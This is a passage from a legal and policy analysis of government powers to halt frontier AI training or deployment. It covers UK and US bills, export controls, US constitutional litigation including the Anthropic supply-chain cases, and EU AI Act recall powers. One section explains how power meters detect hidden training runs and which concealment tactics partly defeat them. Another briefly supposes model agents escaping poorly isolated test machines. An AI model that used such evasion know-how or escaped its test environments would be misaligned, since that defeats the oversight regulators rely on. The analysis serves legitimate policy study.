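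That is a good argument against relying on a British switch to contain a model that runs in American data centres, but it is much weaker when the dangerous system runs in Britain. Shutting down the computers carrying out an attack would help even if copies of the model existed abroad, because whoever was behind it would at least have to start again elsewhere.

The government proposed a different change on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed rules to follow after consultation. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world. Ministers might use such a power to find out that a model is dangerous,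 but it would not give them Sobel's switch. The bill returned to the Commons on 24 November, when MPs voted on a change to one of the Lords' amendments (Ayes and Noes, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)*, 2026).

### The American rule on remote access to chips

The United States already uses data centres to enforce its export controls, which restrict shipments of advanced chips to China. Chinese companies could still use the internet to rent the same chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to prevent this, according to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that administers the controls.

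The rule requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that these are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the bureau sees a risk of diversion.

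The licence requirement depends on who the customer is and applies to harmless and dangerous models alike, so it is not a stop order. But data-centre operators will have to find out who ultimately owns the companies they serve, and officials would need the same information to enforce a stop order.

The rule may also help officials learn where American developers keep computing power abroad. Qualifying American companies are exempt from the new requirement in the five added countries, but whoever exports or transfers the chips must report the transaction. Without these reports, a developer under a training stop could move the run to a foreign site that officials didn't know about.

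### Detecting a hidden training run

If a developer says it has ended a training run and now uses its chips only to serve customers, officials could test the claim with a power meter. In a typical large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, roughly once a second. Power use rises during the calculation and falls during the exchange. Serving customers doesn't produce this steady rhythm, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

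Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a data centre's main supply could pick out the rhythm. The difficulty is that it drifts, since one overheated chip can slow all the others. Their program therefore divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each. In every frame it measures how strongly the power varies at 23 frequencies, from about 0.3 to 1.7 cycles a second. It then finds the path through the frames, one frequency per frame, with the highest score:

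score = (total signal strength − total penalty for changing frequency) ÷ number of frames

Signal strength is the logarithm of how far the variation at one frequency exceeds the frame's median. A path loses one point each time it moves to a neighbouring frequency. Training leaves a strong signal whose frequency changes slowly, so its path scores well. Random noise also has strong points, but they are scattered, so a path that joins them loses much of its score. In one example, a site serving customers scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

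The program needs only two readings a second. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of training runs that nobody had tried to hide, with false alarms in 1% of the five-minute samples from sites without a large run. A day contains 288 such samples, so a site without a large run would set off about three false alarms a day. Officials would therefore have to combine many samples before accusing anyone.

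The researchers also tried eight ways of hiding a run, and only one defeated the program. It varied the amount of work in each cycle to an extreme degree, which could hide up to 73% of the five-minute samples. Over a full day, the program still caught at least 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale experiments, this method also needed 93% to 267% more computing to train an equally good model. If frontier runs behaved the same way, 45 days of hidden training would achieve as much as 12 to 23 days of open training. A developer in a close race might still accept that slowdown.

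These results come from simulated power data. Other machinery with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms, and a large enough battery could smooth the rhythm away completely. Kimpson and colleagues did not model such a battery, or training methods that avoid a shared rhythm. A meter also can't tell which model the chips are training, so it works best when a stop order bans all large training at a site, and is of little use if the developer may continue with another model.

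Sensors closer to the chips pick up more detail. Kimpson and colleagues report that Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a fast current probe around a chip's power cables and distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. They also report that Rahman and Tajdari (2026) identified training with 98.2% accuracy from the chips' own once-a-second readings of power, memory and activity, but accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% when an operator disguised the hardest cases. On-chip readings also come from hardware that the operator controls, whereas the government could install and seal its own meter outside.

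Officials need records to learn which model a developer is training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes registries in which data-centre operators keep the checkpoints, data and settings for each training run, and rates these too as highly feasible in under a year. An inspector could repeat a small part of a run and check whether it produces the recorded checkpoint. An operator could leave a forbidden run out of the registry, but a power meter might reveal the unrecorded training, so the two methods are much stronger together.

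### Where a stop does not reach

None of this helps with weights that a developer has already published, because copies may be running on computers that no one has listed. Even an unpublished model may run in another country, where an American developer would still have to obey an American order but officials couldn't simply walk in and check. The Kill Switch Act would allow investigations abroad only where "consistent with applicable law", which in practice often means with the host government's permission.

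A developer could also split a run across several sites owned by different companies. Each operator might see a job too small to attract attention, and a meter at one site would show only that site's share. To detect the full run, someone would have to add up each customer's computing across all its suppliers, and no single cloud company or data centre has the information to do that.

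## Whether a stop order would survive challenge in United States courts

A developer that lost the use of a leading model would probably sue, and the outcome would depend mostly on which law the government used. A president who halted a training run inside the United States today would probably lose, because no statute clearly gives that power. An order under the FRONTIER Act would be much easier to defend, but the bill's limits on court review would give the developer a serious constitutional argument.

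### Could a president stop a training run today?

An emergency does not by itself give a president new powers. In Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because no statute authorised it. Government lawyers would therefore need a statute, and would probably try the Defense Production Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act or export controls.

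A stop order based on any existing statute would face the major questions doctrine. When the executive claims power over an issue of vast economic and political significance, courts look for clear authorisation from Congress, and a merely plausible reading of the statute is not enough. In West Virginia v. EPA (2022), a case about climate rules for power stations, the Supreme Court was suspicious because the agency had found a sweeping new power in an old law and Congress had repeatedly declined to enact a similar programme. An order to stop training an AI model would raise the same suspicions. It could cost a company billions of dollars, no president is known to have issued one, and Congress is still considering the bills that would create the power.

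The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put defence orders ahead of other customers' orders and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. Most of its powers lapse unless Congress renews them, so they would have to be in force when a stop order was issued. The Act exists to get things made, whereas a stop order would do the opposite. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic in February 2026 that he might use the Act to make the company supply its Claude models without usage restrictions.

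The government could try to use its allocation power to stop a training run, by ordering the data centre to give all its chips to defence work. In 1942 the War Production Board closed most American gold mines, using allocation powers of the kind that Congress later put in the 1950 Act, but it did so because it wanted the miners and machinery for more urgent work. If the government had no use for the chips and acted only because it feared the model, a court would probably see the allocation as a pretext.

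The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest, once the president has declared an emergency over a threat that comes at least in substantial part from abroad. In Learning Resources v. Trump (2026), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the Act does not authorise tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts relied partly on the major questions doctrine and wrote that the doctrine has no exception for emergencies, but only two other justices joined that part. The other three in the majority reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation.

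This ruling is a smaller obstacle to a training stop than the Act's requirement of a foreign connection. The majority reasoned that a power to regulate imports does not include a power to tax them. A ban fits the Act much better, since the Act's list of powers includes prohibiting the use of property. The foreign connection is harder to show if an American company is training a model in the United States and officials fear an accident, because that threat comes from inside the country. The government could point to the company's foreign shareholders, because courts have read "any interest" broadly, or to a foreign state's plan to steal the weights. The plan would be more convincing, but the government would need evidence of it.

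Export controls are the most practical of the existing tools, as the June 2026 directive against Anthropic showed. They cover sending technology abroad and releasing it to a foreign national inside the United States. The Commerce Department could use them to keep foreign engineers away from a training run, which would badly slow a company that employs many of them. It would find it much harder to stop American engineers from training a model on American computers, since they export nothing. A developer would still struggle to challenge such an order, because Congress exempted these decisions from ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging federal agencies. The developer would have to bring a constitutional claim or show that the department had plainly exceeded its powers.

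A stop order might also rest on a more obscure clause of the Communications Act, which lets the president close any "facility or station for wire communication" in a war or when war threatens. Congress had telephones and telegraphs in mind. A data centre that serves customers might fit the wording, but a training run involves almost no communication with anyone, and a court would expect clearer statutory language.

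The president's executive order of June 2026 disclaims any mandatory licensing. It cannot take away a power that Congress has granted, but a developer challenging a stop order would quote it to show that the administration had not claimed such a power.

### The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause

The FRONTIER Act would remove most of these doubts by expressly authorizing stop orders. The major questions doctrine would then matter only in borderline cases, such as if the Secretary tried to stop a model because its training data included a few of another model's answers. A developer could also argue that Congress had delegated too much of its lawmaking power. That argument rarely succeeds, and the Supreme Court rejected it again in FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025), a case about telephone subsidies.

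In exchange, the bill would make section 8 the only way to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, even for the president. In the U.S. House text, the clause covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model on that ground, so officials could not avoid it by labeling a stop order as a chip allocation. A restriction imposed any other way would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue immediately in the federal district court in Washington, without first having the hearing that section 8 provides for provisional orders.

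Congress could probably bind the president in this way, at least over private research. Under Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in Youngstown, which courts still follow, a president's power is weakest when it conflicts with the expressed will of Congress. The president can then win only by relying on a constitutional power that Congress cannot limit. The power to command the armed forces might cover the military's own models or a response to an attack in progress, but it would hardly cover a private company's research.

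The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 gives some reason for caution. It made its procedures the exclusive means for certain kinds of wiretapping, but after the attacks of September 2001 the Bush administration wiretapped without the warrants the Act required, arguing that a later law authorising military force allowed this. For years, the people under surveillance did not know about it and so could not sue. A developer would know it had received a stop order, so the FRONTIER Act's clause should be easier to enforce.

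The requirement that another law expressly mention section 8 to escape the clause has limited force against later laws. In Dorsey v. United States (2012), the Supreme Court explained that one Congress cannot tell a later one what words to use, and that a later law can override an earlier one by implication. If Congress passed the AI Kill Switch Act after the FRONTIER Act, the Department of Homeland Security could argue that the newer law prevails even if it does not mention section 8. This argument would be much weaker if both acts passed together.

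### Acting first and hearing the developer afterwards

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take away liberty or property without due process, which usually means notice and some kind of hearing beforehand. Courts decide how much process is due using the test from Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), a case about disability benefits. They weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the burden of those safeguards. All three factors would matter greatly for a stop order, because the developer could lose hundreds of millions of dollars, officials would be acting on partial evidence, and the government would be trying to prevent mass deaths.

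The Supreme Court has long allowed officials to act before holding a hearing in an emergency. In North American Cold Storage v. Chicago (1908), city inspectors decided that 47 barrels of poultry in a warehouse had gone bad and demanded that the company hand them over to be destroyed. The Court held that the city did not need to hold a hearing first, because people might eat the poultry in the meantime and the owner could sue afterwards if the inspectors were wrong.

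Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining (1981) concerned something closer to a stop order. A federal statute required inspectors to halt mining at once if they found a condition that put the public in immediate danger. Mining companies objected that inspectors could make mistakes, but the Court upheld the procedure, reasoning that every regulatory programme involves some error and that this statute gave inspectors reasonably specific standards. A company could ask for temporary relief, get an answer within five days, and then go to court.

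After Hodel, a developer would be unlikely to establish a right to a hearing before every provisional order. It would have a better chance challenging the review that follows, because Section 8 gives the Secretary 30 days to decide an appeal, rather than five, and keeps most claims out of court in the meantime. "Imminent catastrophic risk" is also a looser standard than one for dangers such as a collapsing mine wall, and applying it requires a forecast about technology that experts disagree on.

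The Court reached different results on the delay in two later cases. In Barry v. Barchi (1979), New York suspended a racehorse trainer for 15 days after a drug test on a horse. The Court accepted the lack of a prior hearing but held that the state had to provide a prompt one afterwards. The state's procedure allowed up to 30 days for a ruling after the hearing, so the trainer could have served the whole suspension before getting one. In FDIC v. Mallen (1988), the Court allowed regulators up to 90 days to decide whether to reinstate a suspended bank official. It relied partly on a grand jury's earlier indictment of the official, which showed that the suspension was not arbitrary.

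A stop order does not require anything quite like a grand jury's approval, but a referral from an independent verifier could serve much the same purpose. An order that follows such a referral would be safer in court than one based only on the Secretary's judgment. The government could also point to the separate procedure for lifting an order.

The developer would gain little by objecting that the Secretary both issues the order and decides the appeal. In Withrow v. Larkin (1975), the Court held that an agency may both investigate and judge a case unless there is some further sign of bias. Section 8 would probably survive a due process challenge if the danger was real and the Secretary moved quickly. It would be most vulnerable if the Secretary skipped the notice and then took all 30 days to decide the appeal. Congress could reduce the risk considerably by adopting the mining law's five-day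 deadline.

### What the Anthropic cases say about notice

In 2026, two courts disagreed about how much notice the government owed an AI company. Anthropic's contract terms barred the Defense Department from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company allow "all lawful uses" by 27 February, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. In early March the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

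On 27 August the California court ruled that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting. The department's only written analysis, a four-page memorandum, warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not access or change a model once the department had installed it, and the government stopped relying on that warning. An earlier chance to respond would have cleared up the misunderstanding. The court also saw no urgency, because the department controlled when it would install new versions.

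A stop order could easily rest on a similar mistake, such as officials believing that a model can reach the internet when the developer has already cut the connection. The developer could correct the mistake in an afternoon, so even a few hours' notice has real value under the Mathews test.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, took a different view of the other designation on 25 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), two of the three judges held that the need to move quickly allowed the department to exclude Anthropic first and hear its response later. They also held that if the department had broken the statute's notice rules, the error was harmless. Anthropic had since seen the material and made its case, and the Secretary had rejected that case.

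Under section 8, the harmless-error ruling could leave the requirement to explain the urgency in writing with little force. Suppose the Secretary of Commerce wrongly skips the notice, then hears the developer and upholds the order. A court could say that earlier notice would have changed nothing, even though the developer had lost a month's work.

For now, the D.C. Circuit's view matters more, because both House bills would send most challenges to courts in Washington. But in an August 2026 decision cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the D.C. Circuit ruled for Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker that the government had labelled a Chinese military company. It said the government had to give Hesai advance notice, access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it, because the government had shown no specific need for urgency. A Secretary who wants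 to act without notice should therefore have evidence that the particular danger could not wait.

### Is training or offering a model protected speech?

Developers would also rely on the First Amendment, since courts have long accepted that computer code can be speech. In Junger v. Daley (2000), a professor wanted to post encryption programs online, and a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But in Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), another appeals court agreed that code was speech and still upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the ban was aimed at what the program did.

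Model weights are harder to defend as speech than source code because nobody can read them as an explanation of anything. A developer would therefore have a better argument from Moody v. NetChoice (2024), where the Supreme Court said that social media companies express themselves when they choose and arrange other people's posts under their own standards. An AI company also decides what its model should and should not say, and trains it accordingly.

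The government would have several replies to an argument based on Moody. The majority did not decide whether the same protection covers feeds that respond only to each user's behaviour, and a chatbot's answer depends heavily on the user's question. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether a company is still expressing itself when it hands its decisions to an AI system. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

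TikTok v. Garland (2025) shows how the government could win even if models count as speech. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices assumed the First Amendment applied but used intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden much more speech than necessary. Congress wanted to keep China from collecting data on 170 million American users, a goal unrelated to what those users said. The Court also gave considerable weight to the government's predictions about national security.

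This reasoning would fit a stop order against a model that hacks computers well. But Congress passed the TikTok law after years of investigation, and the law concerned a company under a foreign adversary's influence. A provisional order would rest on one official's preliminary judgment about an American company. The Court also stressed that its TikTok ruling was narrow, so a judge would have good reason to examine the evidence for a stop order more closely.

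An order based on what a model tells people is harder to defend. If the Secretary acts because a chatbot explains how to make a nerve agent, the danger comes from the content of its answers, and a court might apply strict scrutiny. The government would then have to show that the order serves a compelling interest, which preventing mass murder certainly is, and that it uses the least restrictive effective means. A complete shutdown would avoid singling out a subject, but it would also silence millions of harmless conversations. A narrow order to block answers about nerve agents should win, since it deals with the danger and leaves everything else available.

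Another problem is that Section 8 would let a stop order stand for up to 45 days without a judge's review. In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state film board could block a film before its release only if a court ruled promptly on the ban, and that the board had to prove its case. If a court treated a chatbot like a film, the 45-day delay would probably be unconstitutional.

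The strength of the free-speech objection depends on what the government stops. The objection is weak against an order to halt training, because an unfinished model has no audience yet, and weaker against a ban on internal use by automated agents. It is stronger against an order that cuts users off from a popular chatbot, and strongest when the government forbids a developer to publish weights or to let a model discuss a particular subject.

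### Retaliation against a critical developer

Even if training a model is not speech, the government may not halt training to punish a company for its opinions. A developer that claims retaliation must prove that it engaged in protected speech, that the government took a materially harmful action against it, and that the speech caused the action. The Anthropic cases show that the outcome can depend heavily on causation.

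The D.C. Circuit majority, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), accepted that Anthropic's safety advocacy is protected and that exclusion harmed the company, but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, yet the department awarded it a $200 million contract in July 2025. The department acted only after the company refused a contract term.

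The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California drew the opposite conclusion from largely the same events, holding that the government had not shown it would have taken the same measures if Anthropic had stayed quiet in public. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in the announcement. In its memorandum, the department said the risk had grown because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The department had also tolerated the disputed terms for two years, and it kept negotiating after declaring the company a security risk.

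The California court's account of the motive is more persuasive, because a contract dispute explains why the department would change suppliers but not why it would try to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor. The two judgments are still partly compatible, because they concern different statutes. The D.C. Circuit said it did not dispute the California court's reading of the narrower one. The majority read the 2018 statute before it to cover any supplier that can "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever the supplier's motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read "manipulate" to require deception or subversion, so she did not reach the free speech claim.

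Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still pending in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the ruling exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, of the two designations, only the one under the 2018 statute remains in force.

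A developer challenging a stop order would start from a better position than Anthropic did before the D.C. Circuit. The majority there treated the government as a customer that did not have to keep buying from a supplier it distrusted. An official who orders a company to stop its own research is acting as a regulator, and courts give regulators less freedom than government buyers to react to criticism.

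The result would still depend on the evidence. If technical findings justify the order, the government can argue that it would have stopped the model anyway. The developer has a strong case if the findings are weak, the Secretary has recently attacked the company in public, and a friendlier rival is allowed to keep running an equally dangerous model. A developer's public warnings about its own model are unlikely to protect it, because the government may use a company's statements as evidence of danger as long as it does not punish the company for making them.

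### Compensation for a temporary stop

The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when a regulation goes far enough to count as a taking of property, but a temporary ban usually doesn't go that far. In Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency (2002), officials had stopped construction around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while they prepared a plan to protect the water. The Supreme Court rejected the landowners' argument that a total ban is always a taking for as long as it lasts. It told courts to consider the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action.

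The owners of the gold mines closed in 1942 also asked for compensation. In United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co. (1958), the Court refused it, although the closure had lasted almost three years. The Court reasoned that the government had not taken over the mines and that the war justified severe temporary restrictions. A stop that ran through a provisional order, a final order and two full renewals would last at most 315 days.

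A developer could answer that models lose value much faster than land or gold. A 45-day provisional order would use up a quarter of a model's six-month lead over its rivals, whereas a plot by Lake Tahoe remained after 32 months. This is a fair point about the economic loss, but the developer keeps its chips, staff and weights and can use most of them for other work, and no company can reasonably expect to run a model that threatens mass casualties. The claim would be stronger after a long series of renewals, or against a Kill Switch order with no end date, because the ban might no longer count as temporary.

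As with trade secrets, the usual remedy would be compensation, so a takings claim would rarely lift a stop order. The prospect of a large bill might make officials more careful or make them hesitate when they should act.

### The first weeks without a court

A developer would have to wait until the Secretary had issued a final order before bringing most challenges to a provisional one. It could then challenge both in the federal district court in Washington. Congress can often delay review this way. In Thunder Basin Coal v. Reich (1994), a mining company wanted a district judge to rule on a safety dispute immediately, but the Supreme Court made it go through the statutory procedure first, because an appeals court could consider its objections later.

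Under section 8, however, there might be no later review. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse after 45 days without issuing a final order, the developer could not go to court. It could lose six weeks of training without a judge deciding whether the order was lawful. An official who wanted to avoid scrutiny would therefore have a reason to let the order lapse. This flaw is more serious than the delay itself, and Congress could correct it by allowing a lawsuit as soon as a provisional order ends.

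The bill contains an exception for claims that "this section, or the structure or authority of the Secretary" violates the Constitution. This exception resembles the rule in Axon Enterprise v. FTC (2023), in which Axon argued that the structure of the FTC, which was prosecuting it, was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court let Axon take that claim straight to a district court because a later judgment could not undo the harm of having to appear before an unlawful tribunal. The Court said that complaints about an agency's particular decisions, by contrast, normally have to wait until the agency's proceeding ends.

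A structural claim of this kind would be weak here. Axon complained about officials whom the president could not easily dismiss, whereas the president can dismiss the Secretary of Commerce at will. The developer could also argue immediately that section 8 denies due process to everyone it covers. To win, it would normally have to show that the procedure is unfair in every case, which Hodel makes very difficult.

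The claims most likely to succeed concern a single order. A developer might claim that the Secretary stopped its model in retaliation for criticism, or ignored an obvious technical error. The claim of technical error is clearly outside the exception. Retaliation violates the Constitution because of the Secretary's motive, but the exception mentions only the section and the Secretary's structure or authority. The government would argue that Congress chose those words deliberately.

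A court would probably let a credible retaliation claim proceed anyway. In Webster v. Doe (1988), the Supreme Court considered a law that gave the director of the CIA almost unlimited discretion to dismiss staff. The Court let a dismissed employee bring constitutional claims because Congress had not clearly barred them, and warned that barring such claims from every court would raise a serious constitutional question. A judge could avoid the same question here by interpreting a claim that "this section" is unconstitutional to include a claim that its use against one developer is unconstitutional.

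The exception might also let the developer choose its court. The bill gives the Washington district court exclusive jurisdiction but provides that nothing in the same subsection prevents "a court of the United States" from hearing the exempted claims. A company in San Francisco could reasonably argue that it may file those claims in California.

A developer that defied the order would face daily fines, and the bill provides for up to ten years in prison for anyone who wilfully violates an emergency order. In an enforcement case, the bill forbids courts to reconsider the validity of a final order, and the general bar on reviewing provisional orders seems to prevent courts from reconsidering those too. But in United States v. Mendoza-Lopez (1987), the Supreme Court held that the government cannot base a criminal conviction on an administrative order if the defendant never had a meaningful chance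 to have a court review it. An engineer prosecuted for violating a provisional order that later lapsed would therefore have a strong defence.

### How closely the court would look

A judge may set aside a final order only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. If the Secretary considered the relevant evidence and reached a reasonable conclusion, the judge must uphold the order on that point even if he or she would have decided differently. In Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC (1983), a nuclear waste case, the Supreme Court said that courts must be especially deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. A forecast of how a new model will behave would fit that description well.

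Since Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024), courts have decided for themselves what a statute means, even when it is ambiguous. A judge would therefore interpret "imminent catastrophic risk" independently, then defer to the agency on whether the facts met that definition. Because so much depends on how soon the harm must be, the developer might have a better chance of winning on the meaning of "imminent" than on the evidence.

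A judge can also reject a false explanation. In Department of Commerce v. New York (2019), the Supreme Court sent back an earlier Commerce Secretary's decision to add a citizenship question to the census because his stated reason appeared to be contrived. The precedent would help a developer with internal emails showing that the claimed danger was an excuse. Those emails would be hard to get, since courts normally look only at the record the agency provides.

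The hearing in Anthropic's case suggests that some judges would defer readily to the government. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box". But every frontier model is unpredictable to some degree, so this reasoning would justify an order against any of them. A court that took section 8 seriously would ask for evidence about the particular model.

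### Review under the Kill Switch Act

Under the House text of the AI Kill Switch Act, a company could petition the D.C. Circuit directly on the day it received an order. The bill sets no standard of review, so the court would presumably use the ordinary one for agency decisions, which is almost the same as the FRONTIER Act's.

| | FRONTIER Act, provisional order | FRONTIER Act, final order | AI Kill Switch Act |
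|---|---|---|---|
| Where a challenge starts | No court for most claims | District court in Washington | D.C. Circuit |
| Earliest challenge | After a final order | At once | At once |
| Deadline to challenge | Not stated | Not stated | 60 days after the order |
| Schedule | None | Court must set one within 10 days | Left to the court |
| Can a court pause the order? | Only on an exempted constitutional claim | Yes | Yes |

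Direct access to an appeals court makes the Kill Switch Act easier to defend on due process grounds, even though the company gets no hearing before the order. The drawback for the company is that an appeals court does not normally hear witnesses and would rely on the department's file, which might contain very little a few days after an incident. A district court can more easily take evidence when an agency's file leaves too much unexplained.

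Asking the department to reconsider could also delay the company's court challenge. The bill makes this request optional, but under the D.C. Circuit's longstanding rule, a company that makes one cannot challenge the decision in court until the agency answers. A petition filed before then stays invalid even after the answer comes, so the company would have to file a new one. Since the department has five days to answer, a company in a hurry might do better to skip the request and go straight to court.

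The speed of review is the larger problem. Anthropic filed its petition in the D.C. Circuit on 9 March 2026 and asked for an urgent suspension two days later. The court refused on 8 April, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a war. It expedited the case, but the judgment still came 200 days after the petition. A FRONTIER Act order would have expired by then unless the Secretary had renewed it, but a Kill Switch order would still have been in force.

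## Stop powers already in force in the European Union and in data protection law

Congress is still debating stop orders, but the European Commission has been able to take a general-purpose AI model off the EU market since August 2026. It had not used that power by late November. Data protection authorities have already stopped several AI services under laws that predate ChatGPT, and their orders are the best evidence of how a large AI company reacts when a regulator tells it to stop.

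### What the Commission can require

*Article 93* of the EU's AI Act lists three kinds of measure the European Commission may request from a model provider "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission may ask the provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as technical documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative. It may ask for steps to reduce a risk, but only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk at EU level. It may also ask the provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

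The first of these powers does not cover Article 55, which contains the safety duties for the most capable models, including risk assessment, security and incident reporting. To make a provider improve its security, the Commission would therefore have to complete an evaluation first or fine the provider instead. Yet the power to recall a model has no such condition, so on a literal reading the Commission could recall an unevaluated model but could not order better safeguards for it. The EU courts would probably narrow this gap through the principle of proportionality, which requires EU institutions to choose the least burdensome measure that works.

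A provider must obey a measure that the Commission "requests" under Article 93. The Future of Life Institute lists refusal among the four grounds for a fine. But the Commission cannot switch off a server itself, so it depends on the provider wanting to avoid the fine and keep its European customers.

National regulators can ask the Commission to act, and companies that build products on a model can complain. The scientific panel can send a formal alert if a simple majority of its members agree, and the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers.

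### Dialogue and binding commitments

Before the Commission requests a measure, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

Suppose an evaluation finds that a model's agents can escape from poorly isolated test machines. The provider might offer to cut those machines off from the internet and let outside inspectors check them every month. The Commission would get the problem fixed without proving a breach, and the provider would keep its model on sale.

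Christoph compares this procedure to commitments in EU competition law. In Commission v Alrosa (2010), the Court of Justice held that companies offering such commitments may agree to more than the Commission could have imposed. If the same rule applies to the AI Act, a developer could bind itself to pause a training run even if the Commission had no power to order a pause. This is probably the most realistic way to stop a training run in Europe, although it works only if the developer fears something worse if it doesn't commit.

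Enforcing a commitment is less straightforward. The procedural regulation that the European Commission adopted in July 2026 allows it to reopen a closed case if the provider breaks its commitments or gave misleading information, or if the risk changes significantly. The grounds for fines do not expressly include breaking a commitment, so the Commission might have to request a measure and wait for the provider to refuse it before it can fine the provider.

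### Urgent measures

The same regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings that could lead to a fine. To do so, the Commission must identify an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and find that, at first sight, the provider has infringed the Act. The Future of Life Institute (2026) supported the power during the consultation on the draft, arguing that a faulty model can quickly affect the companies and users that depend on it.

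This power is narrower than the FRONTIER Act's provisional order because it requires an apparent infringement, and a provider might follow every rule and still discover that its model is dangerous. The European power is broader in another respect, because the regulation sets no time limit. Interim measures in competition cases, by contrast, must last for a specified period.

A provider could also dispute whether the power is valid. The AI Act authorised the Commission to write detailed rules for evaluations and fining procedures, but those rules cannot add essential powers that the Act lacks. The Commission would answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, so the regulation only sets out how to do that quickly. Defying an interim measure is also not a listed ground for a fine. In an emergency, the Commission would therefore be wise to base its order on Article 93 as well.

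### The provider's rights and the EU courts

The Act's recitals, which Springlex reproduces, give providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and explain how the provider can challenge it. It must normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond. If health or safety concerns make that impossible, the Commission can act first, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

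If the Commission announced on Monday 1 March 2027 that it intended to recall a model, it could normally do so from 16 March. A provider that received the decision on 16 March would have two months and ten days, until 26 May, to ask the EU's General Court to annul it. The provider could challenge the measure even if the Commission called it a request, because the EU courts look at an act's legal effects rather than its name.

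Suing would not pause the recall. The provider would have to apply separately for a suspension under Articles 278 and 279 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, and the president of the General Court would normally decide the application. The president can suspend a measure briefly even before hearing the Commission's side. For a longer suspension, the provider must show that its case is arguable and that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment. The president also weighs the provider's interests against the public's.

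Lost income rarely counts as irreparable, because money can make up for it later. A frontier developer would argue that it could never regain its lead over its rivals. Even if the president accepted that argument, the developer could still lose. In September 2023, Amazon won a suspension of its duty under the EU's Digital Services Act to publish an archive of advertisements. The vice-president of the Court of Justice reversed the suspension in March 2024. He accepted that Amazon would probably suffer serious and irreparable harm, but gave more weight to the public interest in applying the law.

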